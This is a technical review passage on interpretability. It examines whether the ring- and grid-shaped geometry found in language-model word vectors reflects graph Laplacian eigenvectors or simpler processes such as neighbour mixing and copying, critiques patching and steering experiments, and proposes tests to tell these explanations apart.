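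Neuroscientists meet the problem when they record signals over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA of smooth signals, or of signals shifted in time, gives oscillating components when the data contain no oscillation. Shifts can do this even when every neuron responds with the same single bump. The researchers behind *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explain it with a short calculation. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and its response z(t) is shifted by a small time τᵢ, its signal is approximately

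aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The shifts therefore add a second component, which rises and then falls below zero, so one bump looks like the start of a series of waves. The same calculation applies to a language model if we replace neurons with the coordinates of its vectors, and time with a range of years or numbers.

Dyer and Kording also point out that very different datasets, such as a plain cloud of points and a line drawing of a dinosaur, can have the same PCs. Shinn's result is a reason to compare real data with artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no oscillation, and to look at the original signals as well as the PCs. For shifted signals, a researcher can also estimate the shifts and align the signals before running PCA.

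### The right comparison

Shuffling the data and repeating the analysis is a common safeguard, but it can't rule out smoothness as the cause of the shapes, because shuffling removes smoothness along with any other structure. One commenter on *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about random walks, proposes this test for PCA, using the shuffled data to estimate the range of eigenvalues expected by chance. A random walk would easily pass, so passing shows only that the data have some order.

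A better comparison keeps the smoothness and removes only the process in question. In climate research, *Monte Carlo SSA* tests possible cycles in temperature records against "coloured" noise, in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones, instead of white noise, in which all frequencies are equally strong. In genetics, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explicitly model the similarity between nearby populations and look for the structure that remains.

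For in-context graph tracing, shuffling which vector belongs to which word is still useful, because the words' ordinary meanings give no reason for graph neighbours to be similar. If the real vectors match the predicted shape better than the shuffled versions do, the context has changed the vectors to reflect the graph. To test whether the model does more than mix neighbours, we could take the same words' vectors from unrelated text and add the measured contribution of the previous-token heads. If the first two PCs of the real vectors hold no more variance than those of this mixture, and have the same distortions, mixing is enough to explain the grid.

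## Do models use the graph-shaped geometry they contain?

If averaging the vectors of neighbouring words is enough to produce a grid, the grid may be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's predictions. For example, suppose six words are arranged in a ring and a model gives each word a vector with eight entries. The first two entries place the word on a hexagon of radius 3. Each of the other six entries stands for one word and is 1 if that word is a neighbour and 0 if not. The final layer uses only these six entries to predict the two neighbours. PCA of the vectors shows a hexagon because the first two entries have much more variance than the others, but we could shrink the hexagon to a point without changing any prediction.

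*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* calls a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if an observer can decode it but the model does not use it. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

To find out whether a model uses a geometry, we have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes. Measuring them more precisely isn't enough. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves a vector from one run, and inserts it at the same place in the other. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's own. Patching a whole vector transfers everything in it, including things nobody has identified. Steering changes the model's vector along only one direction, but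 adding a large vector can produce vectors that never occur in normal use.

### Moving a word to another node

Park and colleagues tested whether the leading PCs affect the model's predictions. In the vector of the last word in the context, they replaced the coordinates along the first two or three PCs with the average coordinates of a different word, the target, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model uses these PCs to locate a word in the graph, it should then predict the target's neighbours. They used 1,000 random contexts and moved the last word to every other node in turn. The table gives the fraction of cases in which the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

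| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two PCs set to the target's | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three PCs set to the target's | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Null intervention | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The other two measures for the hexagonal lattice appear to be swapped in the two PC rows. As printed, changing two PCs puts a neighbour among the top three predictions in 32% of cases, while the neighbours receive 69% of the probability on average. A node on this lattice has at most three neighbours. If none of them is among the top three predictions, those three have at least as much probability as all the neighbours together, so the neighbours have at most half. The average could then be at most 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66, below the printed 69%. This does not affect the top predictions in the table.

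These results show that the leading PCs influence the output, but not that the layout of the words within them does. Because the words differ most along the first PCs, giving "apple" the coordinates of "bird" transfers much of what distinguishes "bird" from the other words. A copying circuit that looked up what had followed "bird" could then predict the neighbours of "bird", even if the words were scattered at random in the plane. The third PC helps more than we would expect if the model read positions only from the plane of the ring, although the model might also be using the finer waves. The random vector is a weak control for the same reason as Ransome's random subspace.

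Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the experiment a proof of concept.

### Patching between a ring and a grid

*Belief or Circuitry?* patched entire vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. One prompt in each pair was a walk on a 4×4 grid and the other a walk on a 16-word ring. Both ended on the same word, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from the earlier context. One prompt was labelled clean and the other corrupt. The metric was the average logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) of the last word's neighbours on the clean graph, minus the average for its neighbours on the corrupt graph.

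They then ran the corrupt prompt and, after one layer at a time, replaced the vector at the final position with the one from the clean run. An effect of 0 means the score did not change, and 1 means it reached the clean run's value.

| Patched layer | Effect on the score | Contrast for edges absent from the corrupt prompt (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

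We learn little from the nearly complete effect at layer 30. A Transformer computes its next prediction from the last layer's vector at the final position, so replacing that vector must give an effect of 1 whatever the mechanism. Layer 30 is near the end of this 32-layer model. The effect at layer 16 is more informative because it shows that, halfway through the model, the final position already holds much of the information about which graph the prompt follows.

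The last column was meant to rule out the model replaying word pairs from the prompt. It covers only neighbours whose edge to the last word never appeared in the corrupt prompt. Their contrast is positive by layer 26 and reaches 2.0 at layer 30, which the researchers interpret as a boost to predictions that the corrupt prompt could not have supplied. But the clean prompt contained those edges many times. If the model had copied the neighbours from the clean prompt, the patched vector would carry the copies into the corrupt run and give the same result. Ruling this out would require testing edges that appear in neither prompt.

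The researchers also take the late rise above zero as a sign that local transitions still matter. However, the contrast rises almost linearly with the overall effect. A line through layers 16 and 30 gives a contrast of 0.43 at layer 26, close to the measured 0.49. Extended back to an effect of 0, the line gives about −10 for the corrupt run without a patch. This estimate rests on only three layers, but it implies that patching at layer 16 had already raised the contrast by about 7 logits. The contrast would then have followed the overall effect throughout, and its crossing of zero would not mark the start of anything new.

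### One steering vector for every word

The same researchers also tried steering. They averaged the final-position vectors over 1,000 grid prompts and over 1,000 ring prompts, then subtracted the ring average from the grid average. They added multiples of this difference to the final-position vectors of new ring prompts at layers 20 to 28.

Adding five times the difference between the averages recovered 0.449 ± 0.004 of the gap between the ring and grid scores. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the ring and grid labels gave −0.006. Subtracting five times the difference moved the score 0.192 in the opposite direction. The vector therefore contains a real signal, but adding it once, at its actual size, recovered only 0.087.

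This kind of steering can't test the layout, because it adds the same vector whatever the current word is. Shifting every word equally leaves the distances between words unchanged, so their PCs and Dirichlet energy don't change either. The shift corresponds to the constant pattern, which the spectral embedding leaves out. At most, the experiment shows that the model has a direction that separates grid prompts from ring prompts.

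Even this direction may reflect something simpler than graph structure. A grid walk visits the four inner words twice as often as the corners, while a ring walk visits all words equally often. If the words keep their places from prompt to prompt, a vector that only raised the scores of the inner words would favour the grid's neighbours on average. Shuffling the labels removes this frequency difference along with everything else, so that control can't rule out this explanation. Neighbours whose edges were missing from the ring prompt were also much harder to steer towards, which we would expect if the vector carried little information about individual edges.

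### The energy rises as the ring appears

The normalized energy in the same paper, which corrects for the number of neighbours, rose with context from 0.785 to 0.828 ± 0.076. This doesn't fit the paper's plots, where the ring is only partly visible in the first two PCs at 200 tokens but clear at 1,400.

The rise is smaller than the uncertainty, so the safest reading is that the energy did not measurably change. The ring in the plot can still be real. On a ring, the normalized energy is an average of eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of variance along its pattern. For 16 words, the two smoothest patterns each have an eigenvalue of 0.076, and the other 13 average 1.22. If the ring's plane holds 34% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, the energy is 0.83. Each axis of the ring then has 17% of the variance and every other direction about 5%, so PCA would show a clear ring.

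By the same calculation, 0.785 corresponds to 38% of the variance in the ring's plane. The ring could still become clearer without gaining variance if a strong unrelated feature occupied PC 1 at 200 tokens and its variance later spread over many directions. The paper has no data to test this, so its claim that the internal geometry and the behaviour change together is supported by the plots but not by the energy.

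### Repeating the test walk

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* tests for copying by repeating part of the context. Gemma-2-27B received random walks of up to 1,024 tokens on a 6×6 grid of 36 unrelated words, and was then tested on five-token walks. In the standard condition, neither the test walk nor any four-token stretch of it had occurred in the context. In another condition, the whole test walk had occurred once near the beginning.

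With a long context, the model gave the current word's neighbours clearly higher logits than other words. Repeating the test walk changed the neighbours' logits by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers conclude that the model uses a learned representation of the graph rather than relying only on copying.

The result shows that the model doesn't depend on finding a long verbatim match, but this excludes a narrower kind of copying than the paper suggests. A 6×6 grid has 60 edges, which a walk can cross in either direction, so a context of 1,024 tokens contains each of the 120 possible steps about 8.5 times on average. Repeating the test walk adds one more occurrence of each of its four steps, which would have little effect on a circuit that combined everything that had followed the current word.

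A harder test used the version of the task with hidden nodes, on a 4×4 grid with four words per node. The researchers left out all direct transitions between certain words of linked nodes, then tested the model on them. The model still gave these words higher logits than non-neighbours, though the separation was about 0.8 standard deviations smaller than for ordinary long-context transitions. It can't have copied exact pairs, but the four words of a node share a category, such as animals or food. If "dog" had followed "rain" earlier, the model could favour "cat" after "rain" without a map of the grid, because it already treats cats and dogs as similar.

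Their geometric measure was how straight the path of vectors is from one token to the next. It also does not test the spectral account, because it does not measure how closely the words follow Laplacian eigenvectors. Over five context lengths, straightness and the neighbours' logits had a correlation of 0.99, but both increase with context, so the correlation does not show that one affects the other. The researchers note that they ran no causal interventions.

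### When the model has to answer a different question

The evidence against flexible use comes from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, which tested OLMo-2-13b and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The experiments placed words on 4×4 and 5×5 grids and on lines of 16 and 25 positions. As the context grew, the word vectors generally came to reflect the hidden layout, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, though for some models and layouts the match later got worse.

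They first asked for the next word in two ways. In one, the walk was part of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give a valid next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens. Over 1,000 placements of the words for each model and layout, the models were reliable when continuing the walk but struggled when it was in the user's message, and a context of 1,500 tokens did not help. The layout in the word vectors was about as good or slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

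We would expect the copying circuit to fail this way, because induction heads look for earlier occurrences of the current token. When the model continues the walk, that token is a word from the graph, but in the user-message version it is part of the reply format. The failure shows that a model with a layout in its representations of the walk's words can't necessarily use that layout a few tokens later. The layout may still play a role while the model continues the walk, which is the situation Park and colleagues tested.

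In a second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt contained a walk followed by usually ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two positions below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Most models did poorly, but on the 4×4 grid they reached about 40% for both the one-step and the two-step rules.

The scores of about 40% are close to what simple guessing strategies would give. For the one-step rule, the researchers calculate that picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time on this grid and 52% to 53% of the time on the lines. This strategy doesn't work for the two-step rule, but a model could guess by elimination. The rule maps the eight words in the upper two rows of the 4×4 grid to the eight in the lower two. The prompt shows six of these pairs, which uses up twelve words, and the question uses a thirteenth.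 Picking one of the remaining three at random would also be right 33% of the time, without any knowledge of the grid.

The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that the models could not learn rules from examples. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. They also measured the normalized Dirichlet energy of the same words in the walk and in the examples, and found that the layout was weaker in the examples. (In the text, they define the ratio with the walk's energy on top, which would reverse the meaning of their result. The definition is probably a slip.)

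Neighbour mixing would produce the same decline. If a word's position on the grid comes from the word just before it, the layout should weaken as soon as the preceding word is no longer a neighbour. On this view, the model never built a map that could exist apart from the walk, so it has none to carry into the examples.

The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the difficulty was in working out or using the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models often mentioned a grid of the right size. The researchers had no access to these models' hidden vectors, so the results are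 evidence about their behaviour and not their geometry.

### Finding a path through a memorized graph

Models have been much more successful with graphs that they memorized during training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a star-shaped graph, in which many paths of equal length leave one root. The training data contained every edge in both directions and the complete path from the root to some of the leaves, or end nodes. The model then received a leaf whose path it had not seen and had to write the path from the root to that leaf. The first step from the root is the hard one, because every later step only follows the path that the model has already started.

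With a lookup table, the model would have to find the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the first node of the path. Learning to chain ten lookups should be very hard when the training signal covers only the final answer. A chain with nine correct lookups and one mistake gives no better answer than a random guess, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. The paths also all had the same length and did not overlap, so the model could not start with short paths or reuse parts of those it had seen. In the strictest version, the model trained on only the first step of each path.

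After training on 75% of the paths, which were 6 to 10 steps long, a Transformer and a Mamba model both reached up to 100% accuracy in predicting the first step of paths to unseen leaves. The paper lists the largest graphs as 10,000 nodes in one place and 50,000 in another. A graph of 10,000 nodes with ten-step paths has about 1,000 paths, so a random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time. In an earlier study, where the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, models failed to learn the task even on tiny graphs.

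Two further results connect this success to the node vectors. Models whose node vectors were frozen at their initial values failed to learn the chain of lookups. And models trained only on edges reached high accuracy on unseen paths after further training on the first step alone. The arrangement of the nodes had therefore formed before any path-finding task, and the models could use it for a new purpose. But they received more training before doing so, while the models in the in-context experiments had to use their layouts immediately.

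A model could solve this task using the Laplacian's eigenvectors. In a star with d paths of ℓ steps, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue occurs d − 1 times. The eigenvectors for that eigenvalue give each path its own direction, and a node j steps from the root lies at a distance proportional to sin(jπ/(2ℓ + 1)) along that direction. A leaf points the same way as the first node of its own path and slightly away from the nodes on other paths. The model could therefore find the first step by comparing directions, without a chain of lookups.

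The success does not show that the model uses these eigenvectors. The complete eigenspace for 1,000 paths has 999 dimensions, while the models had only about 400, so at best they could hold a compressed version of it. They could instead give every node on a path the same arbitrary vector as a tag, nearly perpendicular to the tags of other paths, and the leaf would still point towards the right first node. In the spectral embedding of a ten-step path, the first node's vector is only 15% as long as the leaf's, whereas with tags all the vectors would have about the same length. The heatmaps that Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer as evidence show the angles between vectors, which are compatible with both codes.

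### No experiment removes a single eigenvector

None of these experiments removed one predicted eigenvector and nothing else. Park and colleagues changed two or three PCs together, the patching experiment replaced all 4,096 entries of a vector, and the steering experiment added a vector that carried no information about position. Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze all the node vectors before training and did not change any in a trained model.

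Removing a single eigenvector is hard because a Laplacian eigenvector is a list of numbers over words, while an intervention acts on a direction in the model's vector space. We can get a direction by multiplying each word's mean vector by its number in the eigenvector and adding up the results. But deleting that direction also deletes everything else that varies along it, so the deletion removes the eigenvector's pattern alone only if the words' coordinates along the direction follow the eigenvector exactly. In Park and colleagues' grid, about 10% of each PC's squared length lies outside the matching eigenvector. The grid's two smoothest patterns also share an eigenvalue, so an experimenter would have to remove both.

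## Which tests can separate a spectral mechanism from a resemblance?

Energy minimisation, neighbour mixing and the factorization of co-occurrence counts can all produce much the same grid or ring, and smooth drift can produce much the same arch. But these processes differ in the geometry they produce on irregular graphs, in how much variance they give each pattern, and in how the geometry changes when the text changes. The first four tests below use these differences to find the cause of the geometry. The last test removes one predicted pattern, which would show whether the model uses the geometry but not where it came from.

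### An irregular graph, chosen in advance

The researcher should choose the graph, the edge weights, the matrix and the layer before looking at any vectors. This is easy for in-context graph tracing, because the researcher draws the graph. For ordinary concepts, the weights can come from word counts in a separate corpus.

The test also needs a graph on which the candidates make different predictions. On a ring they all predict the same shapes, and on a 4×4 grid the predictions of the unnormalized and random-walk Laplacians are too similar for any realistic measurement to distinguish.

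Thirteen words are enough to separate the candidates. Twelve of them form two groups of six, with each word linked to every other word in its group and to one counterpart in the other group. The thirteenth word, the outlier, is linked only to a single word in the first group. The table gives the leading pattern for each candidate, scaled so that its largest entry has absolute value 1.

| Candidate | Outlier | Its only neighbour | Rest of first group | Second group (average) |
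|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy minimisation (unnormalized Laplacian) | 1 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Many rounds of mixing (random-walk Laplacian) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| One round of mixing | 1 | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.60 |
| M* from adjacent words (top positive eigenvector) | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −1 |

Under energy minimisation, the first PC mostly isolates the outlier, which has 86% of the pattern's squared length, because separating that word strains only one edge and the unnormalized Laplacian weights every word equally. The random-walk Laplacian weights words by their number of links, so the outlier has little weight and the first pattern separates the two groups. The cosine between the two first patterns is about 0.61. M* also separates the groups, but it places the outlier nearer the centre than the rest of its group.

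On this graph we should compare the first PC alone rather than the plane of the first two. The two smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the unnormalized Laplacian are 0.89 and 2.12, so the order of the patterns is well defined. The second pattern is roughly the group split, so comparing planes would hide the disagreement.

Rewired graphs serve as the control. Rewiring replaces two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times, skipping any swap that would duplicate an edge. Every word keeps its number of neighbours, so a long random walk visits it as often as before, provided the graph stays connected. Geometry that reflects only word frequency should therefore survive the rewiring, whereas geometry that reflects the graph's layout should change to match the new graph. In the second case, the eigenvectors of the graph used to generate the model's input should fit the geometry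 better than those of other graphs with the same degrees.

Rewiring would also help interpret a behavioural result in *Belief or Circuitry?*, which fits a curve to the model's accuracy as context grows and finds that the model needs more context for a grid than for a ring. The paper attributes this to the length of the edge list, 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring, and calls it evidence of structure inference. With only two graphs, the fitted complexity penalty cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between a ring and a grid. A rewired grid's edge list is also 96 bits long, so the edge-list explanation predicts the same delay. A different delay would mean that something about the layout matters.

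For word embeddings, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compares word2vec, trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with direct factorizations of three matrices computed from the same text. On a standard test of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0%, M* 66.3%, pointwise mutual information with its negative entries set to zero 50.6%, and plain pointwise mutual information 8.4%. The leading directions of a model trained to factorize M* were also closer to word2vec's than those of the other two matrices. On one word-similarity benchmark, however, M* (0.683) and the version without negative entries (0.690) scored about the same, so the choice of score matters too.

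### How much variance each pattern gets

Candidate mechanisms that predict the same patterns can still predict different variances for them. On a ring of 16 words, the patterns come in pairs, with one wave around the ring in the first pair, two in the second, and so on. After one round of neighbour mixing, a wave that advances by angle θ per word has a variance proportional to (1 + cos θ)², which is 3.70 for the first pair and 2.91 for the second. The ratio between them is 1.27 after one round and 1.27 to the power r after r rounds.

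For an exponential co-occurrence kernel with σ = 1, the amplitude formula gives a ratio of (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²), or about 3.7, in the limit of many words. With 16 words, the ratio is 3.6.

| Process on the 16-word ring | First pair ÷ second | First pair ÷ third |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup with perpendicular vectors | 1 | 1 |
| One round of mixing | 1.27 | 1.94 |
| Five rounds of mixing | 3.3 | 27 |
| Exponential kernel, σ = 1 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
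| Energy minimisation alone | Any value | Any value |

Energy minimisation predicts no ratio because, in Park and colleagues' theorem, every singular value equals a floor that the researcher chooses. A measured ratio therefore cannot support or contradict energy minimisation.

A single round of mixing can't produce a ratio above 1.71, however strongly the heads copy the previous word. A ratio of 3.5 would therefore rule out one round, but it would not distinguish several rounds from an exponential kernel. The third pair does, and it does so without any knowledge of σ or of the number of rounds. If R₂ and R₃ are the two ratios in the table, every exponential kernel on 16 words satisfies

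R₃ − 1 = 2.5 (R₂ − 1)

while any number of mixing rounds gives R₃ = R₂^2.76. Mixing suppresses the finer waves much faster.

Differences between the words that have nothing to do with the graph would add a similar amount of variance to every pattern on average, which would pull both ratios towards 1. If they added 5 units to each pattern, one round of mixing would give a ratio of 1.10 instead of 1.27. We can estimate this background from the pattern that changes sign at every step. Mixing gives that pattern a variance of exactly zero and the kernel gives it about 4% of the first pair's, so most of the variance we measure there is background. Repeating the experiment with the words in new random places and averaging by position on the ring would make the estimate steadier.

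Yang and colleagues came close to this test by plotting the energy along separate eigenvectors from layer to layer, but they did not compare the sizes with a predicted ratio.

### Changing the text and predicting the new geometry

A stronger test of cause is to change the data and predict the new geometry before measuring it. The change should alter the predictions of some candidate explanations but not others.

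A one-way walk can separate a spectral mechanism from a resemblance. Suppose the walk on the 16-word ring always steps clockwise. The words and edges stay the same, so a process that depends only on the undirected graph should produce the same geometry. In the mixing account, each word mixes with only one neighbour, the word before it, and the variance along a wave becomes 2 + 2cos θ. In the co-occurrence account, suppose the model factorizes M* from pairs up to four words apart. After a one-way walk, words one to four places apart all co-occur equally often, and words further apart never do. The second pair's eigenvalue then becomes negative, and the others, except the first pair's, become negative or zero, so a single table of word vectors holds only a flat circle.

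| Process | Ordinary walk: first pair ÷ second | One-way walk |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the undirected graph only | Fixed by the process | No change |
| One round of mixing | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Factorizing M*, pairs within four words | 3.4 | First pair only |

The one-way walk therefore moves the ratio in opposite directions under mixing and under factorization.

Yang and colleagues predicted in advance that the model would ignore random jumps at 1% of steps, but copying predicts the same result. Concentrating the same number of errors on one pair of words would separate the two explanations. In a 1,400-token walk on the ring, 1% is 14 jumps. If all 14 went from one word to the same distant word, that jump would follow about 16% of the first word's roughly 88 occurrences. A copying circuit should then give the distant word roughly 16% of the probability. A model that read its predictions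 from the layout should give it very little, because the two words lie far apart.

To test geometry learned in training, we could add twelve invented words to a corpus, give them unevenly spaced positions on a hidden line, and make nearby words co-occur more often. We would compute M* from the edited text and derive the expected vectors before training the model. The Laplacian of an evenly weighted line would misplace the words. The theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, which uses only whether a word ever follows a context, would predict almost no layout if every invented word appeared at least once in every kind of sentence. In their month experiment, Karkada and colleagues recomputed embeddings from edited counts but did not retrain a network.

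Noroozizadeh and colleagues did retrain when they added self-edges to their linear network's data, and the zigzags mostly disappeared, as the adjacency eigenvalues predict.

### The order in which patterns appear

The processes also differ in their timing. In the word2vec study, Karkada, Simon and colleagues simplified the training loss near its starting point, where all the vectors are small, and chose weights that make every word pair count equally. Training then amounts to fitting the inner products of the word vectors to M* with a squared error. If x is the variance along an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue λ, it changes over time as

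dx/dt = x(λ − x)

At first x is tiny and grows exponentially at rate λ. It then levels off at λ. It reaches about half its final size at the time

τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/x₀)

where x₀ is its starting value. With x₀ = 0.0001, a pattern with λ = 10 reaches half its size at τ = 1.15, when a pattern with λ = 5 has reached only 0.6% of its own. The stronger pattern is nearly complete before the weaker one becomes visible, and the loss falls in steps. Patterns that share an eigenvalue, such as the two waves of a ring, appear together.

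The steps depend on small starting values. With x₀ = 1, the weaker pattern would already have reached 43% of its final size when the stronger one reached half, and no clear sequence would appear. The derivation from random starting vectors also drops terms that Karkada and colleagues expect to be negligible but have not rigorously bounded. Their experiments support the derivation, since ordinary word2vec, with its usual large starting values and random batches, learned its directions in much the same sequence, although the directions mixed slightly during training.

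The order in which a model learns patterns also depends on how the loss weights its errors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a next-token model with a squared-error loss, a different weighting made the model learn all the patterns at once. The absence of a learning sequence would therefore not rule out factorization, but a sequence that matched the predicted times would be hard to produce any other way.

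The competing explanations differ in what they imply about the order in which patterns appear. Mixing in a trained model acts as soon as a word has a predecessor, so all the patterns should appear at once and in fixed proportions. A lookup gives no reason to expect smooth patterns to be stored before rough ones. In the Node2Vec-style model of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the leading patterns grow, while the unwanted ones are present early and later fade away. The energy theorem describes only an end point, so it implies no order.

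The same comparison works over context length, if we treat each new token as a step of learning. Suppose the model gradually fitted the ring's co-occurrence counts as word2vec fits M*. With eigenvalues of 3.7 and 1 and the same small start, the ratio between the first two pairs would begin near 1, climb past 1,000 while only the first pair had grown, and then fall back to 3.7. Under plain mixing, the ratio would stay constant from the first few hundred tokens. We can distinguish the two by plotting the variance of each pair in a fixed-length window against context length. Arditi concedes that plain mixing should make the grid visible earlier than it is, which is evidence against the simplest version of that account.

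### Removing or rotating one subspace

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the geometry. To find out, we have to change one predicted subspace at the final position and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

Rotating a plane disturbs the representation less than deleting it, because rotation preserves lengths and distances within the plane. On the 16-word ring, rotating the plane of the first pair by 22.5 degrees gives every word the coordinates of the next word. A model that reads positions from this plane should then shift its predictions by one place, so for the word at node 5 it should favour nodes 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 6. A copying circuit that recognises words by other directions should still predict nodes 4 and 6.

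If the first pair is deleted, the strongest remaining pair goes around the ring twice and so puts opposite words on the same point. If the model relies mainly on these two pairs for position, its errors should then fall on the neighbours of the opposite word. General damage would instead spread the errors over all the words.

The control has to disturb the vectors as much as the test does, which the random directions in earlier experiments did not. After one round of mixing, the first pair has a total variance of 7.40 and the second 5.83, so deleting the second pair moves the vectors as far, on average, as shrinking the first pair's coordinates to 11% of their size. If only shrinking the first pair's coordinates moves predictions to other nodes, the size of the disturbance cannot be the reason.

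A copying circuit might still use the plane to recognise words. To rule this out, we can leave one edge of a grid out of every walk. The surrounding edges should still place the two words it joins fairly close together, but the text contains no example of the step to copy. We would first check that the model gives the missing neighbour more probability than other unlinked words. If it does, and this advantage disappears when we remove the predicted plane but remains under the matched control, the model is using the layout to predict a step it could not have copied.

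With word embeddings, researchers can choose specific predictions in advance. Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of leading eigenvectors account for most of the difference between word pairs such as "went" and "going". As they allowed the model more eigenvectors, the direction shared by such pairs first became clearer, and then noisy eigenvectors obscured it. Deleting the few eigenvectors that carry verb tense should therefore damage verb analogies much more than other analogies. Karkada and colleagues varied the number of eigenvectors but didn't delete selected ones.

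### How the main studies score

In the table, "passed" means the result matched a prediction that the rival explanations in that test do not share. "Weak" means the result agreed with the study's account, but the design did not rule out a rival explanation. The first two tests only compare finished geometries, so they can rule out a cause but can't establish one. The tests of changed data and order of learning give more direct evidence about cause.

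| Study | Irregular graph or rival matrices (cause) | Variances (cause) | Changed data (cause) | Order (cause) | Removal (use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Weak | No prediction | Failed for weekdays | Not tried | Weak |
| Yang and colleagues | Weak | Weak | Weak | Not tried | Not tried |
| Arditi | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Failed | Not tried |
| Ransome | Not tried | Not tried | Weak | Not tried | Weak |
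| *Belief or Circuitry?* | Not tried | Not tried | Weak | Not tried | Not tried |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Not tried | Weak | Passed in a linear network | Weak | Not tried |
| Karkada and colleagues, months and years | Weak | Weak | Weak | Not tried | Not tried |
| Karkada and colleagues, word2vec | Passed | Passed | Not tried | Passed | Not tried |
| Nava and Wyart | Weak | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

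Park and colleagues' account fails on the weekday result because it predicts the new ring in the first two PCs, but the ring appeared in the third and fourth. Arditi's account fails for mixing with a constant strength. A version in which the copying grows stronger with context could still pass, but the rate of increase would have to be specified.

*Belief or Circuitry?* gets no mark for removal because its interventions did not isolate a predicted subspace. The passes in the word2vec row are for M* and two related matrices. No graph Laplacian was tested, and the model has only a single layer of word vectors.
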